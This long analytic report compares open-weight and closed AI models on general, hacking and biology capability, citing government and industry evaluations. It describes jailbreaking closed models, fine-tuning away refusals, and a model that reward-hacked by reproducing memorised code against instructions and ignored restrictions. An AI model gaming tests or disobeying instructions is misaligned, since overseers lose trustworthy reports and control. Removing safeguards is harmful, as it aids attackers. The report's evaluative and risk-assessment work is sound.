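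On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the open model is level with both closed ones. Its score differs from Mythos Preview's by 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either score. The test is nearly saturated, so it can't measure how far ahead the stronger model is. CAISI's three mathematics tests have the same problem, since all five models CAISI compared scored 95% or more on each.

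PortBench gives a very different result. CAISI wrote the test itself and keeps it private. A model must rebuild a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. Mythos Preview passed nearly twice as many of them as GLM-5.2. The gap is wide partly because PortBench is hard enough to separate the models, and perhaps also because no developer could train on the test.

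Private tests are meant to avoid contamination, which occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model towards a public test without training on its questions. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

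The LessWrong analysis looked for the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark it set score thresholds, usually 5% apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For example, o1-preview came out in September 2024, and R1 passed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, in January 2025. *How far behind are open models* puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

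That comparison is suggestive, but it has weaknesses, several of which the analysis lists. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about which thresholds to count, with people overruling some of them. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions private, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower the models' scores. Some of the private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, for instance, which could have inflated closed models' scores and made the gap look larger. On the other hand, the method counts a gap only once an open model has closed it, so the average leaves out abilities that no open model has matched yet, which are the ones for which an attacker would want a surrogate.

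Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a similar suspicion about Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*. He wrote that it matched or trailed the best closed models on the usual benchmarks but was brittle in a way that suggested tuning to those tests. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3.

Even two broad indexes can disagree about how far behind a model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. CAISI estimated a six-month lag for the same model. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18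 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the leading open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

### Do the tests bring out an open model's full ability?

A tester who sets a model up badly will underestimate it, a problem known as under-elicitation. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a special prompt from Z.ai, so CAISI used the prompt. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. A serious set-up error is therefore unlikely to have affected CAISI's GLM-5.2 scores.

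These scores may still understate what a determined attacker could get from a model. CAISI ran every model it tested with the same general-purpose agent software and a fixed token limit per task. An attacker with one goal could build better tools and use more tokens. That applies to closed models too, but the attacker can also train an open model further on the task, with no provider watching. The open model's real lag on a harmful task could therefore be shorter than the measured lag, though nobody appears to have estimated the difference on a broad index.

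CAISI left the models' refusals in place, which hardly affects a measure of the general lag because models rarely refuse mathematics problems. In a test of dangerous knowledge, however, an open model's refusals make the lag look longer than it is for someone who has removed them, while a closed model's refusals make it look shorter.

### One lag for many harms

General indexes include few tests directly related to harm. Of the 59 tests in Epoch AI's index, only ExploitBench and Cybench are plainly tests of hacking. Artificial Analysis divides its Intelligence Index equally between knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. An open model could gain several points on either index by improving at office work and mathematics without becoming more useful to a criminal.

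Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models overall but far behind them at browser exploitation. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third of all models, with 57 points to the leader's 60, and by Raschka's measure it was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. But it completed no browser exploits in CAISI and AISI's test, while the best closed models completed about half. Judging the risk from its general lag would therefore have understated how useful closed models still were to attackers for that task.

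A general lag can also overstate how far behind open models are at a particular task. On a separate scale for hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to a model from February 2026, two months newer than the one it resembled overall. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index score and still be very capable in its own field. A developer, or an attacker with enough money and data, could train an open model that lags by a year in general but is close to the frontier at one dangerous task, so a long general lag does not rule out any particular hazard.

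## How large is the gap in hacking ability?

Hacking has an unusually good record of direct comparisons between open and closed models, and they show that the gap depends on the part of the attack. By June 2026, open models were close to closed ones at spotting flaws in code. In August, GLM-5.3 nearly matched a closed model from April at turning known flaws into working exploits. In October, the best closed models were still well ahead at carrying out a whole attack on a network.

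### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

UK AISI has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023, but it did not publish an estimate of the gap until July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April and GLM-5.2 from June. AISI chose them because each may have been the strongest open model at hacking when it came out.

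AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as exploiting a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI compared the models' average success rates.

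GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's unpublished tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. AISI also ran a longer version with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

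The other test was a single long attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that CAISI and AISI later used to test Kimi K3. The network has about 20 machines in four separate parts, and the model starts with access to one of them. It must then complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on the network, which was more than seven months. CAISI had put the same model about eight months behind overall, and The Decoder's *China is falling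 behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI also found it closer to the older GPT-5 on cybersecurity.

GLM-5.2's lag is four months if it matches Opus 4.6 and seven months if it matches Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released less than three months before Opus 4.6. AISI has more confidence in its results on narrow tasks than in those on simulated networks, because it has only a few of the networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a plan that runs over many hours.

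Part of the disagreement probably also comes from how success rates compound over many steps. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attack. A model that finishes the whole attack seven times in ten, as the best public closed model did, would have to succeed at 98.9% of individual steps. A model that finishes one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, would need to succeed at only 93.1%, so the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. If both options cost the same, jailbreaking the closed model would be worthwhile for one step only if it preserved at least 94% of that model's success rate. For the whole attack it would need to preserve only 14%, provided that the jailbreak kept working throughout. These percentages are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry a failed one.

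AISI warned that its result gave no indication of whether open models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Evidence from the rest of the summer largely settled that question, at least for exploits.

### Finding flaws

Breaking into software takes a flaw and code that exploits it. An attacker can find a new flaw or use one that is already public, so finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Open models caught up with closed ones first at finding flaws.

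Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June on tests of GLM-5.2 by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Semgrep tested whether models could detect insecure direct object references, a common mistake in which a website gives a record to anyone who requests its number, without checking that they are allowed to see it. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code scored 37% and 28% in two configurations. Semgrep's own product, which combines a model with software built for this task, scored 53% to 61%.

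These percentages are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a tool's reports that are real flaws) with recall (the share of the real flaws that it reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Equal F1 scores don't show that two models are equally useful to an attacker. A tool with 39% precision and 39% recall has an F1 score of 39%, and so does one that finds 90% of the flaws but raises three false alarms for every real one. An attacker would much prefer the second, because one usable flaw is enough and checking false alarms takes only time, whereas a defender has to find every flaw and has limited staff to check reports.

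GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 challenges in Graphistry's test, the most of any open model and as many as some closed ones. Claude Opus solved 35 when run inside Graphistry's Louie.ai software. That seven-challenge difference is small for a test of this size, and some of it comes from the software.

A harness, the software around a model, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens when it gets stuck. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open models trailed Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. One open model, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as GLM-5 but different post-training by Z.ai, so Iozzo concludes that post-training matters more than architecture. Both findings suggest that ordinary bug-finding tests understate what a well-funded attacker could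 get out of an open model.

The importance of harnesses also makes security vendors' claims hard to interpret. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, claimed in June to be outperforming Mythos in several tests. That result may come more from the company's software than from the model inside it. Results also depend on how much the tester has narrowed the search. Judging whether one short function contains a bug is far easier than searching a browser's millions of lines of code for a bug that may not exist, so a weak model can look strong on the easier task.

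By August this part of the gap was too small for a common benchmark to measure. Z.ai's own results for the model, *GLM-5.3*, give it 84.5% on CyberGym, and the other models in the table score between 77.2% and 83.8%. CyberGym gives a model a description of a flaw, and the model has to produce an input that triggers it. Axios describes this as a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities, but noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that triggering a described flaw is a different skill from finding one. The noze article also cites a result from the CyberGym paper, in which manual checking of 759 raw crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes, so someone who can't do that checking wouldn't know which crashes matter.

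GLM-5.3 relied on memorised code in Irregular's October tests, which is another reason to discount scores for finding flaws. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted bug by comparing it with the version being tested. Memory would probably help little with a real undiscovered flaw, because the original contains that flaw too. Help Net Security reports that in some runs, though, the memorised code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

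Irregular then ran separate tests in which it explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to get the right answer. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by breaking its rules. A criminal has no reason to mind this cheating, but it means that a score based only on correct answers can overstate how well a model would do on software it has never seen.

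### Building a working exploit

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it considered the public tests of exploit writing too easy to measure the model's ability. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out over the following month. Anthropic worked with the researchers behind both to test Mythos Preview, which ranked first on each.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models credit for intermediate steps toward arbitrary code execution. The lowest step is making the program reach the faulty code and crash. Higher steps include reading and writing any part of the program's memory, and then controlling which instructions the program runs next.

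Open models were on the lower steps in July. CAISI and AISI gave GLM-5.2 an overall score of 24% and Kimi K3 32%. Kimi K3 never reached the top step. The two institutes called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting limited them to a few tests, so CAISI estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

Z.ai announced the open model GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Axios, Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. Its table also includes the scores that CAISI and AISI measured for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Z.ai appears to have used the same scale. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July, so GLM-5.3 is nearly level with it on partial progress.

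Anthropic's test at the end of September gave a similarly close result for complete exploits. Anthropic made 410 attempts, possibly ten at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If so, GLM-5.3's 50 successes could be spread across most of the flaws or concentrated on as few as five. The difference would matter to an attacker, because a model that can exploit only five of the flaws is useless against the rest.

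Anthropic also has a private benchmark, Binary Exploitation, that no other developer can have trained on. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program's next instructions in four of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. The difference could be luck, since if two equally good models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about 12% of the time. Given the ExploitBench results, though, it is more likely a real improvement from a very low starting point.

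Z.ai was launching GLM-5.3, so it had as much reason as Anthropic to publish a high score for the model. Because the two companies shared this incentive, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is. Anthropic did have some reason to show Mythos Preview ahead, but that model was no longer its best.

Two government bodies have since tested GLM-5.3, and their results support the companies' claims of a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. It found the model's exploit-writing ability to be more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits the rise from 24% to 54.4% on ExploitBench.

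CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking that it had evaluated. It used four benchmarks and combined the results with item response theory, which it also uses for its general scale. ilSoftware.it's *Anthropic* gives three of the scores: 40.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. The scores vary so much between benchmarks that each is hard to interpret without other models' scores on the same test. CAISI's combined estimate put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems.

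CAISI's four-month estimate is the most useful one for GLM-5.3, because CAISI doesn't sell a model and used several tests. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI, and The Decoder suggested after the DeepSeek evaluation that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But such an agenda would give it a reason to exaggerate the American lead, and four months is at the short end of the published estimates.

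Benchmarks use flaws that already have fixes, so Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for new ones. In one session, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of devices connected directly to the internet. Experts guided the model in these sessions, so the results don't show that a beginner could do the same.

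An attacker with less skill would probably start from a flaw that is already public and hope that the victim hasn't installed the fix. GLM-5.3-Flash built its $20.40 exploit from public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other. According to ilSoftware.it, the exploit also got past Pointer Authentication, a protection built into some processors. Open models can speed up attacks on public flaws without being good at finding new ones.

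### Carrying out the whole attack

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine. Stealing a company's data or locking its computers takes many more steps, and closed models have kept more of their lead in these longer attacks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, the average was step 11 for GLM-5.2, step 17 for Kimi K3, and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest, ahead of Mythos 5.

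Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs. This shows that an open model can do it, but the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Four publicly released closed models had completed the attack before it. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in.

Irregular's tests of successive open models show a similar order of progress. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model was strongest on self-contained technical tasks and solved three that required several stages of exploitation. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on the same kind of task, including some browser exploitation, and particular skill at turning partial access into a complete attack chain. These results can be consistent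 with Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench, since Irregular's browser tasks may have been easier, and a model can use existing exploits well without being able to write a new one for V8.

GLM-5.3 went further and completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which Irregular based on real incidents. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. From one compromised application, the model reached services inside the network, built alternative connections between machines and ran commands on several of them at once. It wrote its own tools for extracting data and repaired them when they broke. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

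The closed models had improved by then. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Its lead over GLM-5.3 is too large to attribute to chance, although easier scenarios could explain part of it.

These results don't show how the models would do against a company that is watching its network. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a noisy attack can score as well as a quiet one. Its designers also built in a path for the attacker to find. GLM-5.3's tendency to ignore restrictions might be more of a problem in a real attack, where an attacker who tells a model to stay away from a monitored server needs it to obey. The lack of defenders raises the scores of both open and closed models, and nobody appears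 to have tested whose scores would fall more if defenders were added.

### How long did the gap stay closed?

The lag estimates for hacking range from four months to more than seven.

| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network attack | More than 7 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
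| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking scale | 4 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking scale | About 4 months |
| Barry, autumn | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6–7 months |

AISI and CAISI reached the same figure for GLM-5.2 with different tests, which makes four months fairly credible for that model on tasks of moderate length. The two figures for GLM-5.3 may be compatible. Four months before its launch was April, when Mythos Preview came out, which fits the near-tie on ExploitBench. Six to seven months before the launch was January or February, when Opus 4.6 was current, but that model solved none of the private tasks on which GLM-5.3 had four successes. If Barry counted back from the autumn instead of from August, his estimate also points to the spring. Epoch AI's index may also include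 more of the long tasks on which open models are weaker.

GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits by the day GLM-5.3 was announced. Anyone, including attackers, could download it two weeks later, about four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI describes such a lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic tried to use it through Project Glasswing.

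However, GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models from the day it launched. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's own launch figures put it more than 20 points behind both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 76.5%. On ExploitGym, it had 105 successes with two hours per task, while the best closed model in the table had 216. The difference grew with six hours per task, as GLM-5.3 gained another 25 successes and the closed model another 77. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai itself considers the model better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them in depth.

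The remaining gap depends on which closed models an attacker can access. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is higher than the scores CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If Z.ai's score holds up, attackers had no reason from late August to jailbreak either of those models to write exploits. But a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that kept more than about 71% of its ability would still have beaten GLM-5.3 at equal cost, and GPT-6 Astra has since raised the standard for whole attacks.

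Newer open models may have narrowed the gap again. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong general score in November is weak evidence of that, because its predecessor did so badly at browser exploits.

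## How large is the gap in biology and chemistry?

Open models have come close to closed ones on written questions about biology. These results are weaker evidence of danger than a hacking score. Testers can run an exploit and see whether it takes over the computer, but they won't build a biological weapon to check a model's advice, so they ask about laboratory work instead. Someone with good answers would still have to obtain materials, handle them without accidents and notice when an experiment had gone wrong, and a model may help with only part of that.

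Government testers have also published less on biology. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 rates the model's hacking and overall ability, but its only biology results concern which questions the model will answer. When CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 in July, they tested only hacking. The most thorough public comparison of open and closed models in biology appears to be OpenAI's from August 2025, made before it released gpt-oss.

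### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Testing only the released version of an open model does not measure how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend more than a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

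The researchers first trained the model until it refused almost nothing, which left its general ability largely intact. For biology, they then trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. They put extra work into finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at this task.

They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, as an upper limit on what a jailbreak could deliver. The table shows the four tests that OpenAI ran itself.

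| Test | What it asks | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
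| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an unpublished protocol failed | Not stated | Worse | Significantly better |

The expert scores are calculated in different ways. The 80% for Tacit Knowledge is the score of the answer that most experts chose, while the 54% for ProtocolQA is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished.

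The scores were so close that an attacker who wanted written answers about biology had little reason to jailbreak o3 once gpt-oss was available. The attacker also wouldn't have needed the full million-dollar effort. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser.

However, OpenAI had a more worrying model in biology than o3. A few weeks earlier, it had released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, meaning that the model might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 because o3 fell below that level. Their study shows that gpt-oss probably did too, but it does not measure how much more an attacker would have gained by jailbreaking ChatGPT Agent instead.

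The comparison with the other open models is also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. They therefore probably underestimated what the same attacker could do with those models. When the released version of gpt-oss had no browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

The scores also show why written tests are hard to interpret. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of 20% on long answers about biological threats. But despite the extra training, it stayed well below the experts at finding out why a protocol had failed, which is closer to what a person in a laboratory needs. The multiple-choice test had little room left to show improvement, because the best open and closed models were within five points of the experts (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk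 Management*).

### Why the same training did little for hacking

Wallace and colleagues trained another copy of gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints.

The two changes that helped most in biology helped little with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try the browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or waiting on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of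 the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private machine, but on a live system they would attract attention.

In 2025 an open model could know a lot of biology but be too poor an agent to attack a network. GLM-5.3 has since completed some of Irregular's simulated attacks, so that contrast has probably faded. In biology, better agents may matter mainly because they can help with longer research and planning, which question-and-answer tests hardly measure.

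OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but would not significantly advance it. The company had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it acknowledged that its results were noisy and that it might have missed some of the model's ability. Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues worried that small increases add up over a series of releases. They also warned that even small open models might reach a dangerous level of capability if progress continued.

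### GLM-5.2 answers more, but how well?

By the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 had replaced gpt-oss as the open model that worried evaluators. The safety non-profit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

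If SaferAI counted refusals as failures, the lag in biology may look shorter than it is. Dropping the refused questions would not settle how long the lag is, because the remaining questions may be easier or less relevant to harm.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did, with and without a public jailbreak, and in more detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. As in its hacking test, CAISI scored the answers for detail, not accuracy, so the results show how readily GLM-5.2 discusses the subject but don't show whether its advice would work.

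SaferAI saw no refusals in biology while CAISI saw some, possibly because they framed their requests differently. GLM-5.2 may refuse biology requests mainly when they are openly malicious, as it did with hacking requests, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

These refusal rates matter for a less capable person who uses the model unmodified, but not for an attacker willing to alter the weights. The less capable person faces a lower barrier with GLM-5.2 than with a US closed model and may never need a jailbreak.

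General science scores are the closest thing to a recent measure of ability in biology and chemistry. CAISI ran FrontierScience with short-answer olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored about 94% as high as Opus 4.8, a difference within the margin of error, and about 90% as high as Mythos Preview. Someone with GLM-5.2 would therefore have little to gain from jailbreaking either closed model. But olympiad questions don't measure laboratory skill.

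Evidence specific to chemistry is even scarcer. OpenAI's framework puts chemical and biological weapons in one category, but the main tests in the gpt-oss study were all about biology, as were CAISI's sensitive questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers both subjects. It found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Those results are for the most advanced models, so they show the level open models would have to reach, but not how close they are to it.

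### What developers say their closed models can do

The strongest claims about biological help come from developers, who can test their models without safeguards. After ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex and its other recent models as High in biology and deployed them with matching safeguards. This doesn't necessarily show that a novice would succeed with the models' help, because a developer can apply safeguards as a precaution.

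Anthropic has two levels. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. This is close to OpenAI's High level. CB-2 is the ability to significantly help better-resourced teams make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

In its June 2026 system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but does not cross CB-2. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 and not at the higher level, CB-2.

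Developers may struggle to show that a model falls below such a line. Zhang reports that Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that ruling this out would soon become difficult or impossible with existing methods. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

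Open models may already be near the lower level, based on a rough comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of that model, as High in biology. If GLM-5.2 is as strong in biology as it is in general, anyone could download a model near that level by June 2026, about 11 months after ChatGPT Agent's release. This inference relies on general scores, which were badly misleading about Kimi K3's hacking ability. If it is right, a novice seeking help with a known threat had less to gain from jailbreaking a closed model than OpenAI's safeguards might suggest.

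A well-resourced group already has the basic knowledge, so it would want the help that distinguishes Mythos 5 from weaker models, and no public test shows an open model providing it. Such a group may also be better able to develop a surrogate attack. Closed providers have at least a chance of catching people who seek this help from their models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

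### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's knowledge improves people's laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

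Those percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the rates nearly equal. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from AI lowering the success rate by about nine points to raising it by about six. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement for beginners on the full sequence, but it leaves open a six-point rise, which would nearly double their chances. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the main outcome could also miss real progress on earlier steps. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group did better on most individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant.

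The trial matters for surrogate attacks because the attacker always has the option of using no AI. Let B be the success rate without it. If a failed jailbreak leaves the attacker no worse off than before, the closed route adds

p × (C × (1 − t) − B)

With B at 6.6% and C no higher, the gain is zero or negative whatever p is, so using a capable open model as a surrogate to raise p adds nothing either. Even at the favourable end of the interval, where C is about 12.7%, a surrogate that raised p from 10% to 40% would add less than two percentage points, before subtracting any jailbreak tax or the cost of the attack.

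The trial used models from mid-2025, roughly the same age as gpt-oss. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The newer models have more knowledge and can work through longer problems, and UK AISI has found them increasingly able to support people during laboratory work, so a repeat of the trial might well give a different result. A repeat would also need to include people with some training, because the original tested beginners and Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced actors.

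### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model

Developers can also deliberately widen the gap for a single hazard by filtering a model's training data. Biology looks like a good candidate because much of the harmful ability depends on specialised knowledge, which a model could in principle lack and still be good at writing, programming and mathematics. Hacking is harder to separate because the skills used to break software overlap with those used to write and defend it.

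The results in biology conflict. Some studies that Casper and colleagues review found that filtering training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but it did not do so in gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out harmful text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology.

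Removing half of a dataset is mild filtering, since a fact that appears in many documents will usually survive. Studies that removed more may have had better results for that reason, but Casper and colleagues caution that developers seldom disclose how much they filtered, so precise comparison is difficult. One approach they describe used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. They also point out that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again. Larger models that learn more from each document might need stricter filters, and a model might still piece together a dangerous ability from text that looked harmless.

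An attacker can try to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Wallace and colleagues took the gpt-oss result as a sign that this would not bring quick gains, though they accepted that adding back the filtered documents might help. It is simpler to give the model a browser. Browsing substantially improved OpenAI's models on biology tests, and a filtered model could look up facts it never learned. The attacker could also look up those facts without the model, so the added risk depends on how much better the model is at finding and combining them.

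The clearest recent example in a large model comes from hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data and practice environments from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's internal hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so the share it failed doubled. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth in ability without reversing it. Nobody had independently verified these figures, and Moonshot did not have to show that the loss would survive further training by an attacker.

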